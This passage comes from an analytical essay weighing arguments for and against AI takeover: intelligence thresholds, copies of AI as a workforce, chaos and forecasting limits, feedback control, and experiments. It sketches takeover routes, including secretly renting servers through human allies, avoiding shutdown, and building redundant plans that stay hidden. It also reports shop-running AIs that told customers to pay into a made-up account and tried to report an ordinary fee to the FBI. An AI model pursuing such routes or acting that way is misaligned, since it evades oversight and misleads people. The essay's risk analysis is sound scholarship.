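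Barak and Edelman draw an analogy with computing. Very simple computing systems can perform only some kinds of calculation, but a system that passes a certain threshold can simulate any other computer, given enough memory and time. Beyond that threshold, what it can do depends on the total resources available rather than the complexity of each part. They suggest that humans passed a similar threshold, and that predictions of AI taking control assume a second one, for which Barak and Edelman see little evidence.

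These are good reasons not to expect AI to repeat the jump that separated humans from chimpanzees. But the qualifier "given enough time" matters a lot in a conflict. A pocket calculator might in principle be able to finish the same calculation as a supercomputer, but not within this century. An AI could have a large advantage over humans without passing any new threshold, by doing the same kind of thinking faster or in more places at once.

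### Cats, emus and gnats

In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski looked for cases where the more intelligent side loses. He imagined the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking was severely disabled, so even if he knew everything about cats, he would have had no way to persuade an unwilling one. An AI on a server would be in a similar position, since it would have to talk people into things. Einstein had a working body, but Cegłowski thinks he would have needed brute force and the cat would have put up a good fight.

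The cat example shows that an intelligence advantage may be useless in a particular encounter, but it is weaker evidence about who ends up in control. Owners do get cats to the vet, usually with a carrier, some food and a closed door, and they also decide where cats live and whether they breed. People are harder to confine than cats, but they understand offers and threats, and an AI that had learned from human writing would know a lot about which ones work.

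In Cegłowski's other example, Australia sent soldiers with machine guns in the 1930s to kill emus that were damaging farms. The birds scattered, and the soldiers failed despite being more intelligent and better armed. This suggests that a clever plan may not work against a large, dispersed population. But the emus did not win control of Australia, and humans in their position might survive while an AI decided what happened to the land.

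Grace has a stronger example: elephants are far more intelligent than gnats, but they do not rule them or obviously have more control over the environment. Species of every level of intelligence live alongside one another, so greater intelligence does not generally lead to dominance. Humans are the exception, and they also have by far the most cumulative culture of any animal.

Cegłowski makes the point about culture too, saying that Intel's best chip designers, alone on a desert island, would need centuries before they could make microchips again. That sounds right, but the AI on the server is connected to the society that makes the chips.

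### Reading the library and copying the reader

An AI could read a large part of what humans have written, so it would not have to start where Alice did. Grace accepts this, and guesses that AI systems will be better than humans at extracting information from shared human knowledge and at coordinating. If so, AI may be in an even stronger position under her account of human success than under the individual-intelligence account. Her main reservation is about tacit knowledge, which people pick up from customs, one another and the objects they inherit.

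An AI's opponents already have the knowledge it gains by reading. To get ahead of them, it has to combine or extend that knowledge, and a single AI would be competing with millions of people doing the same. Copying could remove this disadvantage. A company that has trained one AI with human-level skills can run many copies of it, and the copies could divide up work and share results as human researchers do.

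Karnofsky built his 2022 argument on this possibility. He imagines an AI, arriving around 2036, that can do roughly what a human working remotely from a computer can do. He estimates that training it takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The number of copies that the same computing power could run for a year is

10^30 / (10^14 × seconds in a year) ≈ 300 million.

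That is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Google or Intel, more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. It is also 3,000 times the workforce of the Manhattan Project, which more than makes up for Grace's factor of a hundred thousand. However, the copies could do only the part of such a project that people can do at a computer. Karnofsky expects the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it.

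The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. If the AI took a hundredth of the computation to train and ten times as much to run, the answer would be about 300,000 copies, which is closer in size to a large company than a large country. An AI built sooner, with less computing power, would therefore probably start with fewer copies. Amodei more recently estimated, based on the computing clusters he expects by about 2027, that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even one million copies at those speeds would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people, except where they had to wait for the physical world or for slower software.

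Karnofsky summarises Bostrom's superpowers but sets them aside, because he thinks AI systems with only human abilities could still defeat humanity. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans," he writes. His argument therefore avoids the objections about Alice, Newton and the lost explorers. If anything, those examples support it, because they suggest that humans became powerful by having a large population with shared knowledge.

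Karnofsky instead assumes that the AI systems want to overthrow humanity and coordinate with one another to do it, and asks only whether they would succeed. Whether copies would really cooperate is a separate question. The AI systems would also have to avoid being switched off, and he admits that their dependence on servers makes their task harder. But he expects them to find some property where they can run safely, perhaps with the help of human allies.

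A society of AI copies may also be less inventive than one with the same number of people. In Henrich's account, larger and better-connected populations produce better technology partly through lucky mistakes and chance combinations of ideas. Three hundred million copies of one AI would begin with the same knowledge and blind spots, so the hundred-millionth might add very little. The copies could become more varied by working on different problems, and could pass on what they learned faster than people can. Nobody knows how these effects would balance, but counting each copy as a person probably overstates how inventive the copies would be at first.

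Large organisations are another test of the numbers argument. Grace observes that much of the case for AI risk also applies to corporations, which pursue goals and can do far more than any individual. Yet people do not generally expect corporations to end human control. One important difference is that corporations consist of humans, who can refuse orders or report crimes. A company staffed by copies of a misaligned AI would lack that protection.

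### The argument that survives

The argument from human dominance works better with a different explanation of how humans came to dominate:

1. Humans dominate other animals because many of them pool their knowledge and pass it on, and each is intelligent enough to take part.
2. AI systems could have most of that knowledge, exist in comparable numbers and work together.
3. With enough resources and freedom to act, such a population could rival humanity.

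This version does not imply that a single AI somewhat smarter than a human would take over. History also does not settle what a single AI vastly smarter than every human could do, because no such mind has existed.

Grace's account of Bob also suggests that resources and freedom to act depend on other people. How much someone gets from society depends heavily on whether they have a job, money, citizenship or an audience. People may choose not to give AI systems any of these. An AI that works without wages makes its owner richer, and its discoveries usually go on sale to everyone instead of staying private. If AI systems can't own property or vote, and everyone is suspicious of them, they could be very intelligent and still gain power slowly or not at all.

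That makes limits on the roles people grant to AI an important safeguard, but people have reasons to loosen them. Businesses will want to put capable systems in charge of valuable work. Grace herself imagines persuasive AI systems presenting themselves as an oppressed minority and asking people to hand them power. Formal rights might also matter less than they seem to. Karnofsky suggests that human allies could rent servers and buy property on an AI's behalf. Everything would legally belong to a person, and the authorities could find it hard to tell that an AI was in charge. The AI would still need allies willing to do this and keep it secret.

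## How far ahead a more intelligent agent can plan

Finding human allies, renting servers in their names and keeping the arrangement secret could take an AI years. Over that time, many things could happen that the AI did not expect. Barak and Edelman base their 2022 case against an AI takeover on this unpredictability. They accept that a future AI may process information far better than any human, but argue that the advantage shrinks as plans get longer and involve more people.

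They separate goals by how soon someone can judge the result. Designing a bridge, writing software and winning at chess are short-term goals, because people can check the design, run the software or see who won. Setting a strategy for a company or a country is a long-term goal, since nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. Their argument goes roughly like this:

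1. A plan to take over the world would take years and depend on how a great many people react.
2. The further ahead an agent tries to predict such things, the more uncertainty remains, however well it reasons.
3. Beyond some point, even the best predictor does no better than someone with a simple rule of thumb.
4. So superior intelligence would give an AI little advantage in making such a plan.

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. An AI adviser can explain its suggestions in terms the human understands, such as selling at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy with no short explanation, much as a chess program sacrifices its queen based on thousands of possible continuations. The board would have to trust the AI blindly for years. Barak and Edelman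 see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, so they expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive.

One reader of their essay replied that an AI needs only one brilliant strategy that works, so they would have to show that every such strategy fails. That's true, but the AI would also have to know in advance which strategy would work. Another reader objected that scientists have long-term goals too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, when it was far from clear that it would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. If intelligence helped them, it can help achieve long-term goals, at least where the difficulty lies in the problem itself and not in what other people will do.

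### How fast small errors grow

The best reason to think that uncertainty defeats even a brilliant planner comes from chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they grow at a steady rate, a forecast stays useful for a time

T = (1/L) ln(D/d)

Here d is the error at the start, D is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, and L is the rate at which errors grow. Errors double every ln(2)/L. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by ln(1,000)/L, which is only about ten doubling times. If errors double every day, a thousandfold improvement adds ten days and a millionfold improvement adds twenty. Heninger and Johnson (2023) describe this as a logarithmic return in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an article for AI Impacts. A more intelligent agent could build better instruments and models, but the errors would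 keep doubling unless it could change the system itself.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) describes a flat, frictionless table with three round discs, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from the others. The player wants the ball to bounce between the discs for as long as possible. Two balls on slightly different paths hit a disc's curved edge at slightly different angles, so they leave in different directions and move further apart on the way to the next disc. Each bounce multiplies the gap between them by at least 2 × 5/2 = 5.

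Suppose the two balls start an atom's width apart, 10^−10 metres. After 12 bounces the gap has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than a disc's radius, so one ball could hit the next disc in the middle while the other missed it. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain. No agent, however intelligent, could predict the game beyond about 12 bounces.

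AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games by their "headroom", meaning how much better than the best humans anyone or anything could do. Noughts and crosses has none because people already play it perfectly, while chess has plenty, as computers have shown. Predicting pinball has little because the task soon becomes impossible for everyone. A player who knew the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of it after three or four bounces. A machine could do much better than a person, but it still couldn't plan a whole game by predicting the ball's path.

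It is less clear how much of a takeover plan would resemble pinball. AI Impacts thinks markets are probably chaotic to some extent, and that parts of the human brain are chaotic on timescales of less than a second, so even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original. But people still predictably turn up to work and pay their rent. Barak and Edelman say in a footnote that they don't claim companies and societies meet the formal definition of chaos, and nobody has a value of L for politics to use in the formula. A planner may also need only averages, just as an insurer can estimate how many drivers will crash without predicting which ones. Heninger and Johnson accept that such statistics are often predictable in simple chaotic systems, though they can change unpredictably in more complicated ones.

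### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the standard example of chaos, and scientists can check their forecasts every day. Zhang, Sun and colleagues reported in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2018) that the best forecasts were useful up to about 10 days ahead, compared with 7 days three decades earlier. To find out how much better measurements could extend this range, they ran a leading European weather model repeatedly from starting conditions that differed by a tenth of the uncertainty in real measurements. By day 15 of a forecast for the winter of 2015–16, the runs had little more in common than random samples of weather for the time of year. Northern Europe had a severe cold spell, but one run predicted slightly above-normal temperatures there.

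Zhang and colleagues concluded that cutting today's starting error tenfold would extend useful forecasts by up to five days. Each further tenfold cut seems likely to add less time than the last, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow much faster than errors in large weather systems, and then spread to the large ones. In Penn State's *Predictability limit*, Fuqing Zhang put the ultimate limit at about two weeks on average. If errors grew at a steady rate, every tenfold cut would add another five days, and forecasters could look as far ahead as they liked by measuring precisely enough.

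Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged that limit with GraphCast, an AI model that learned to forecast from past weather. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the average error at ten days by 86%. They also adjusted a smaller set of 61 forecasts to fit 32 days of weather. These forecasts kept some skill until day 33 and met the usual standard of usefulness until about day 27.

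Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing how the weather turned out. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such conditions exist. It is also uncertain whether the adjusted conditions were more accurate. When Vonich and Hakim put them into another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the average improvement peaked at 21% on day four, when GraphCast's improvement was 62%. Some of the adjustments probably made up for GraphCast's own errors.

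A follow-up experiment supports this suspicion. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting conditions, and the forecasts improved by a similar amount. They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also helped Pangu-Weather. The gap between the two models' average improvements narrowed from 64% to 10%, which suggests that the accepted changes corrected real errors in the weather data.

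AI weather models may also make the atmosphere look too predictable. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that tiny errors grow too slowly in these models, and traced the problem to training data that leave out small, fast processes. The version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward a day at a time was skilful for 9.3 days, while the version that moves an hour at a time had more realistic error growth but was skilful for only 2 days. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four newer models also struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors.

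Vonich and Hakim's best reply is that they tested their forecasts against records of real weather, not weather generated by GraphCast. The starting conditions contained only about 1.6% as many numbers as the month of weather they had to match, so the adjustments can't just have stored the answers. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems less than scientists have assumed. It now seems less certain that the atmosphere itself imposes the two-week limit, but a forecaster who doesn't already know the future still faces a similar one.

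The history of these models is also a reason to be cautious about setting limits on what a smarter agent could predict. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that forecasting weather from past data alone would take about 10^30 years of records, but current models learned from about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day that closely resembled today, whereas neural networks learn general patterns, including the average effect of small processes missing from their data. A superhuman planner might find similar shortcuts in human affairs. The pinball example suggests that it would still reach a limit eventually, but we might badly misjudge where that limit is.

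### Plans that need few predictions

Heninger explains that professional pinball players catch the ball on the flippers and aim for ramps that score points and bring it safely back, rather than trying to predict 12 bounces. He takes this as evidence of a ceiling on skill, since players improve by avoiding the chaotic part of the table. A commenter on LessWrong's *You can't predict a game of pinball* replied that control usually means avoiding such situations. Another commenter, on the same site's *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, expected a capable AI to choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

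*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that chaos limits human planners too, so if it made ambitious plans impossible, humans could not have carried out any. The post also points out that an agent can sometimes control a chaotic system without predicting it. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically, but vibrating it fast enough holds it upright.

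An AI planning a takeover might earn money, acquire computing power and gain allies without knowing what it would eventually do with them, because these help in most possible futures. It could also prepare several ways to complete each stage of its plan. If a plan has ten stages and each method of completing a stage works half the time, then with one method per stage the plan succeeds about 0.1% of the time. With three independent methods per stage, it succeeds about 26% of the time, even though the AI is no better at predicting which method will work. Adjusting the plan as results came in would improve its chances further.

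Real attempts would rarely be independent, though. A failed bribe could lead to an investigation, which would make every other method harder. Keeping options open also costs money and leaves more evidence. This approach therefore works much better for an AI that can fail quietly and try again than for one that has to stay hidden. Governments and companies also keep their options open, and they start with more options.

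Barak and Edelman's argument seems strong against a plan in which every event has to happen as the AI predicted, but weaker against an AI that gathers resources and waits for an opportunity. AI Impacts adds that long-term success may depend on rules of thumb, but that finding good ones and knowing when to use them is hard. As the future becomes less predictable, each extra bit of intelligence helps less, but the best possible performance may still take just as much skill. AI Impacts expects an AI's advantage to be smaller than people might think, but not close to zero.

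Even a small advantage can be enough if the AI can use it many times. An agent that wins 52% of even bets has about a 90% chance of being ahead after 1,000 independent bets. Trading in a market resembles this kind of repeated betting more than starting a coup does. How much a small advantage would help therefore depends heavily on whether an AI could gain power through many small contests or would have to win a few large ones.

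### Chief executives and doctors

Barak and Edelman's evidence about people comes from the Swedish army's test scores. Doctors, economists (about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean), and lawyers and judges (0.9) all scored higher than the chief executives of large companies. Barak and Edelman think that leading a company involves longer horizons than these professions, so they see the chief executives' lower scores as a sign that intelligence becomes less useful as horizons lengthen. They argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, chief executives would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above the mean.

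The data are good. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used records for men born between 1951 and 1980, about 90% of whom went through enlistment. The army tested them at 18 or 19, before most of them had careers, so their later jobs can't have affected their scores.

But the averages reflect who gets each job, not how much intelligence helps someone in that job. Medical schools choose students largely for academic ability, while company boards also want experience, charisma and contacts. AI Impacts notes that a trade-off between intelligence and a quality like charisma could explain the Swedish scores. A board might choose a charming candidate over a cleverer one, even though someone with both qualities would do better than either. An AI might not face the same trade-off.

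The scores also rise with responsibility. Chief executives averaged about 0.4 standard deviations above the mean at firms with 10 to 24 employees, about 0.6 at firms with 25 to 249, and 0.85 at larger firms. Dal Bó and colleagues found a similar pattern in politics, where ability rises from unsuccessful candidates to council members, mayors and members of parliament. Politicians also score higher than their own siblings, so family background doesn't explain the whole pattern. This is weak evidence too that intelligence matters at least as much when plans are longer and involve more people, because tougher competition for the best jobs could produce the same pattern.

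The proposed threshold of three standard deviations is too strict. Doctors don't meet it either, and few people would conclude that intelligence hardly matters in medicine. The gap between doctors and the chief executives of large firms is only about a third of a standard deviation, or 5 points on the usual IQ scale, so it is weak evidence about a machine far outside the human range. Barak and Edelman do have a reasonable reply about human candidates, which is that chief executives are expensive and companies would probably have hired cleverer ones if that reliably made them more money.

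### Learning to carry out long tasks

An AI would also have to learn to plan over long periods, and Barak and Edelman doubt that current training methods teach this well. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and gets a reward when it succeeds. If the reward comes only at the end of a long task, and any step might lead to a dead end, most attempts get no reward and the system learns very little from them.

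If each step of a plan has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of completing n steps is 0.99^n, which is 37% for 100 steps but only 0.004% for 1,000. Barak and Edelman explain that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, had two advantages. A game allows only a limited set of moves, and the program could go back to an earlier position and try a different move, which a company can't do after a bad year.

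The calculation is very sensitive to the error rate. If the chance of a dead end falls to 0.1% per step, 37% of thousand-step attempts succeed, and at 0.01%, 90% do. A system that can recognise and undo its mistakes does better still. Developers can also reward partial progress, or train a system on short tasks and hope that the skills carry over to longer ones. Long tasks are therefore hard to learn by blind trial and error, but much easier for a system that starts out fairly reliable.

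AI systems have become much better at long tasks since 2022. METR's "50% time horizon" is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. For leading models, it grew from a few minutes in 2023 to more than ten hours in 2026. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

This progress counts against the idea that fading training signals would limit AI to short tasks. It is weaker evidence about plans lasting years, partly because METR needs tasks whose results it can score, so most of them are short-term in Barak and Edelman's sense. A 50% success rate is also low for a plan in which failure means discovery. If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, a 16-hour horizon at 50% would correspond to only about 14 minutes at 99%. The true figure could be higher or lower, because some parts of a task are harder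 than others and models can correct some of their errors.

### AI forecasters and shopkeepers

Forecasting contests are a closer test of whether intelligence helps people see further ahead, because they ask about events such as elections and wars. Barak and Edelman cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to concentrate on questions that are neither too easy nor hopelessly hard, where effort helps most. In 2025 a system from the start-up Mantic finished in the top ten of a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, ahead of most of the human entrants but behind the best. Matching the best humans would not show how much more forecasts could improve. If much more capable systems then kept increasing their lead, the limit on accuracy would have to be well above human skill, but if each better model scored nearly the same as the last, that would suggest they had reached the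 limit. Contests usually ask about the next few weeks or months, so the limit for longer forecasts could be much lower.

Companies have also begun to test AI systems as managers. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers through the office chat system, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, let staff talk it into discounts, and told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

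Anthropic later gave the shop newer models and better tools for tracking costs and stock, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic also appointed a second AI as chief executive to keep the shopkeeper disciplined, but it approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused. Making the shopkeeper follow a fixed procedure before quoting a price seems to have helped more.

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench simulates the same kind of business, which lets researchers repeat the test many times. In the original 2025 version, the better models usually made a profit, but every model failed in some runs. A model might misread a delivery date, decide that its stock had gone missing, and never recover. In one run, a model tried to report the machine's ordinary daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

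These failures happened because the models were gullible and careless and sometimes lost track of what was going on, not because of chaos or the difficulty of seeing years ahead. Better training and tools can reduce these problems. Human managers also make profits without predicting the distant future, so a profitable AI shop would not refute Barak and Edelman. They predict that an AI chief executive would have little advantage over a good human one with AI advisers. Testing that would take many pairs of competing companies and several years, since a single winner might just have been lucky.

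## Learning from experiments and feedback

A shopkeeper who doesn't know how much cola people will drink in July can order a few crates, see how quickly they sell, and change the next order. Control engineers call this closed-loop action, in which an agent observes the results of what it does and corrects its course. An oven with a thermostat works this way, adjusting its heat according to the temperature it measures. In open-loop action, the agent follows a plan fixed in advance, as a toaster on a timer does when it heats bread for two minutes whether the bread is fresh or frozen.

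Feedback can make a plan work even when its details can't be predicted in advance. No driver could list beforehand every turn of the wheel for a 100-kilometre trip, because a gust of wind or a badly parked lorry would make the list wrong. An ordinary driver who can see the road manages easily and only has to predict a few seconds ahead. But the driver has to keep watching the road and steering, and the trip takes as long as the car needs to cover the distance. An AI that relied on feedback instead of long-range prediction would likewise need time and access to whatever it was trying to control.

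### What an observation is worth

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much observing a system can help someone control it. They measured uncertainty as entropy:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the system X is in state x, and the unit is the bit. A lamp that is equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of 1 bit. A system equally likely to be in any of 1,024 states has 10 bits, and a system in a known state has none. To control something, an agent has to bring it from many possible states into the few it wants, which lowers the entropy. Touchette and Lloyd proved that

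ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

A controller C that observes a system before acting removes an amount of entropy ΔH_closed. Without observing, it could remove at most ΔH_open. The first quantity can exceed the second by no more than the mutual information I(X;C), which is the number of bits the observation supplies about the system's state X, so each bit of observation adds at most one bit of control.

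Suppose the lamp is in another room, and its only control is a button that switches it between on and off. Pressing the button without seeing the lamp leaves the odds at fifty-fifty, so ΔH_open is zero. Someone who can see the lamp gets one bit of information and can always make sure it ends up off. If they watch through a faulty camera that shows the wrong state 11% of the time, they get only about half a bit, and the lamp ends up on 11% of the time.

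If the button is replaced with a switch that has a marked "off" position, nobody needs to see the lamp to turn it off, because moving the switch to "off" works from either starting state. An agent therefore needs fewer observations if it finds actions that lead to the same result from many starting points. One example is Bostrom's suggestion that a smart designer would choose parts that fit together like Lego bricks. Intelligence could help a lot in finding such actions, but someone still has to make the switch that allows them.

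In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd define ΔH_open more carefully, as the most entropy that a fixed action could remove from any starting mix of states. The definition has to cover more than the actual starting mix because an observation narrows the possible states, and an action that would have removed little entropy before the observation may remove a lot after it.

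They also applied the limit to chaotic systems. If errors double at every step whatever the controller does, the controller must gather at least one bit per step to hold the system in place. To keep such a system within a certain range for 100 steps, an open-loop controller would have to know the starting point about 2^100, or 10^30, times more precisely than the width of the range, which is impossible in practice. A closed-loop controller only has to find out at each step which half of the range the system is in. Both need 100 bits, but the closed-loop controller can collect them one at a time with a crude instrument. It can also respond to disturbances that began after the start, which no measurement of the starting point would reveal.

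The inequality covers a single action, though *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) points to similar results for repeated ones. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies the same approach to turbulence, a complicated system, using feedback at a wall to reduce the drag of the fluid flowing past. Nobody can calculate the entropy of a government, so for a takeover the inequality is only a guide to what an agent would need. Touchette and Lloyd also point out that control takes more than reducing uncertainty. For example, someone can know exactly where a falling piano is and be too weak to stop it.

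A smarter controller can choose better things to measure, waste less of each measurement and find actions that need less checking. But it can't extract more information about a system from an observation than the observation contains. An AI that steers a complicated plan therefore has to keep sensing and acting, and anyone who cuts off its sources of information pushes it towards acting without feedback. Delays also make feedback less useful. If errors double every hour, a report that arrives ten hours late has to be about 1,000 times more precise to be as useful as a fresh one.

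An AI also risks discovery when it runs experiments that other people might notice. If each experiment carried an independent 2% risk of discovery, 50 of them would carry a 64% risk. An AI intelligent enough to need only ten would face an 18% risk. The more experiments an AI can replace with intelligence, the more likely a hidden plan is to stay hidden and the less time it takes.

### A superintelligence and a falling apple

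Yudkowsky argues in his story *That Alien Message* (2008) that a superintelligence would need very little data. The story is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and people like Einstein are common. Stars across the galaxy begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit a second. After about seven weeks, Earth has received half a megabyte, and the flickering stops for ten years. Scientists spend the decade studying the pattern and come to suspect that it is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. By the fifth picture, they can predict what they will see.

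The senders turn out to be slow-witted aliens who are running our universe as a simulation. Humans work out the aliens' psychology, talk them into granting access to their network, and gain a foothold in the aliens' world. This takes three days of the aliens' time, counted from the first conversation. Humans are in the position of an AI, and the aliens are in ours.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that learning from data has a limit, since an extra bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But he thinks humans are so far from this limit that it offers them no protection.

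Edison could have searched his 1,600 filament materials in 11 tests if each test had ruled out half of the remaining candidates. He couldn't do this because testing one material, such as bamboo, gave him little information about the others. A better theory of materials would have let him learn about hundreds of candidates from one test. Intelligence can probably replace many experiments when a theory can capture what the candidates have in common, but few when each candidate has to be tested separately.

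The computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied to the webcam claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). A video of falling apples is poor evidence even for Newton's theory that masses attract each other, because the apples fall downwards, not towards each other. By Newton's formula, the gravity between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move each one only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. To explain the fall by Newton's theory, the AI would have to imagine an enormous mass out of view, when a constant downward force would explain the same frames more simply. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

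titotal included pictures of an apple and some grass for readers to ponder, then revealed that both were computer graphics made without either theory of gravity. An AI that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

Some commenters defended Yudkowsky. One argued that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory when both are written as fundamental laws, so a superintelligence would consider both until it had evidence to decide between them. Yudkowsky only claimed that the theory would be under consideration, which is easier to defend than the version titotal attacked. But to build anything using the right theory, an AI has to know which theory is true, and titotal seems right that three frames of an apple can't show which one is.

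The humans in the story rely on experiments done by the aliens. They read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the results than the aliens did, then get an unsuspecting alien to do physical work for them. They also have half a billion years to think. So even if the webcam claim were true, the story would be about an AI that still relies on a civilisation's laboratories and workers but makes much better use of them.

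### Laws, particular systems and computing time

An AI with internet access can look up general relativity instead of deducing it. The laws of physics that matter for everyday engineering are the same everywhere, and humans have written them down. But the AI can't work out the state of a particular system from those laws alone. A physicist who understands silicon perfectly still can't say how a given piece will conduct electricity without knowing what impurities it contains. Similarly, nobody can deduce a randomly chosen six-digit door code, however well they understand the person who set it. They have to get the code's roughly 20 bits of information from another source, such as a look at the keypad or a talkative employee.

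Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for laws of nature, since a short formula can explain many observations. It is much weaker for particular systems, because facts about them can be unrelated to anything the AI has seen. Yudkowsky accepts that a bit of data gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. A takeover plan would mostly need knowledge of particulars, such as who has access to a building, whether a component works, and how a general will respond to orders that look odd. These facts also change, so the AI would have to keep checking them.

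Even an AI that knew the laws and the state of a system might be unable to calculate what would happen next. Quantum mechanics describes electrons by their wavefunction, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of them. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Even with space divided into only ten points in each direction, storing the wavefunction of those electrons would take 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

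Physicists use approximations instead, and the more accurate ones take longer to compute. To predict a crystal's band gap, which determines properties such as the colour of an LED, they can use a fast method that is often wrong by a factor of two. A more accurate method is still off by around 10% for some simple crystals, and its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons. If a calculation took 100 minutes for 100 electrons, it would take about 19,000 years for 10,000.

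These figures rule out brute force, but a smarter agent would look for shortcuts, and protein research shows that it might find some. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, and calculating the fold atom by atom takes an enormous amount of computation. DeepMind's AlphaFold avoids most of that computation because it learned to predict shapes from examples, and for many proteins its predictions are close to laboratory measurements. The difficulty of exact simulation therefore did not mean that computers couldn't predict protein shapes.

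AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over about half a century. It made those experiments far more valuable, but it still depended on them. It predicts a molecule's shape, but someone designing a new molecule to do a job also has to know how it will behave among thousands of others. In a field with no such collection of past results, someone would have to do the experiments first.

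In "Thinkism", a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, Kelly wrote that no AI could study every past experiment on nuclear fission and have working fusion a day later, because thinking about potential data doesn't produce the data. Experiments on living things are especially slow, taking days, months or years. Kelly's argument that experiments would slow an AI down is convincing, but his examples are new and difficult technologies. An AI that could reach its goal with existing technologies would avoid most of the wait.

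Large engineering projects are slow too. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. An AI that thought instantly would still need time to build and test. Even if thinking, meetings and paperwork took up 80% of the F-35's 15 years, three years would remain. These projects also had to wait for budgets and protect their crews, so three years may overestimate the time an AI would need to make simpler, uncrewed weapons. But the F-35's makers had factories and government support and didn't have to hide, so an AI without those advantages could take longer.

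The writer Sarah Constantin also thinks that an AI must interact with the physical world to master it. In 2023 she argued against AI doom mainly because she doubted that machine learning would produce real intelligence. In *Rethinking AI* (2024), she gave up that doubt and said she expected the industry to create minds as fully intelligent as ours. But she still thinks that papers, manuals and diagrams leave out too much for an AI to invent things that work first time. She is willing to bet that every drug that enters clinical trials will have been tested on cells or molecules in a laboratory before any testing on animals.

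She would probably win, but the bet doesn't test her claim very well. Such laboratory tests are cheap compared with a failed trial, so a sensible company would run them even if an AI's predictions were right 99% of the time. A better measure would be the number of candidates that chemists have to make and test for each successful drug. If it fell from thousands to a handful, thinking would have replaced most, though not all, of the experiments.

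### Reed's argument that skill needs practice

These limits apply to an AI that already exists and wants to get something done. Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, an AI policy organisation, argues that lack of feedback would also stop a superintelligence from developing inside a laboratory. Many people expect AI systems that can do AI research to improve themselves until they excel at everything. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives roughly this argument against it:

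1. Nobody becomes skilled at most kinds of work without practising.
2. For most tasks, AI companies don't have data that a model could practise on.
3. Better sample efficiency, meaning learning more from the same amount of data, can't fix this, because in most cases the data does not exist.
4. Simulations and synthetic data, which AI systems make for themselves, can't fix it either. An AI can't judge success at tasks it doesn't yet understand, and some data arises only from dealings with people whose preferences nobody knows in advance.
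5. So for most work outside coding, the data will become available only when companies deploy AI throughout the economy.

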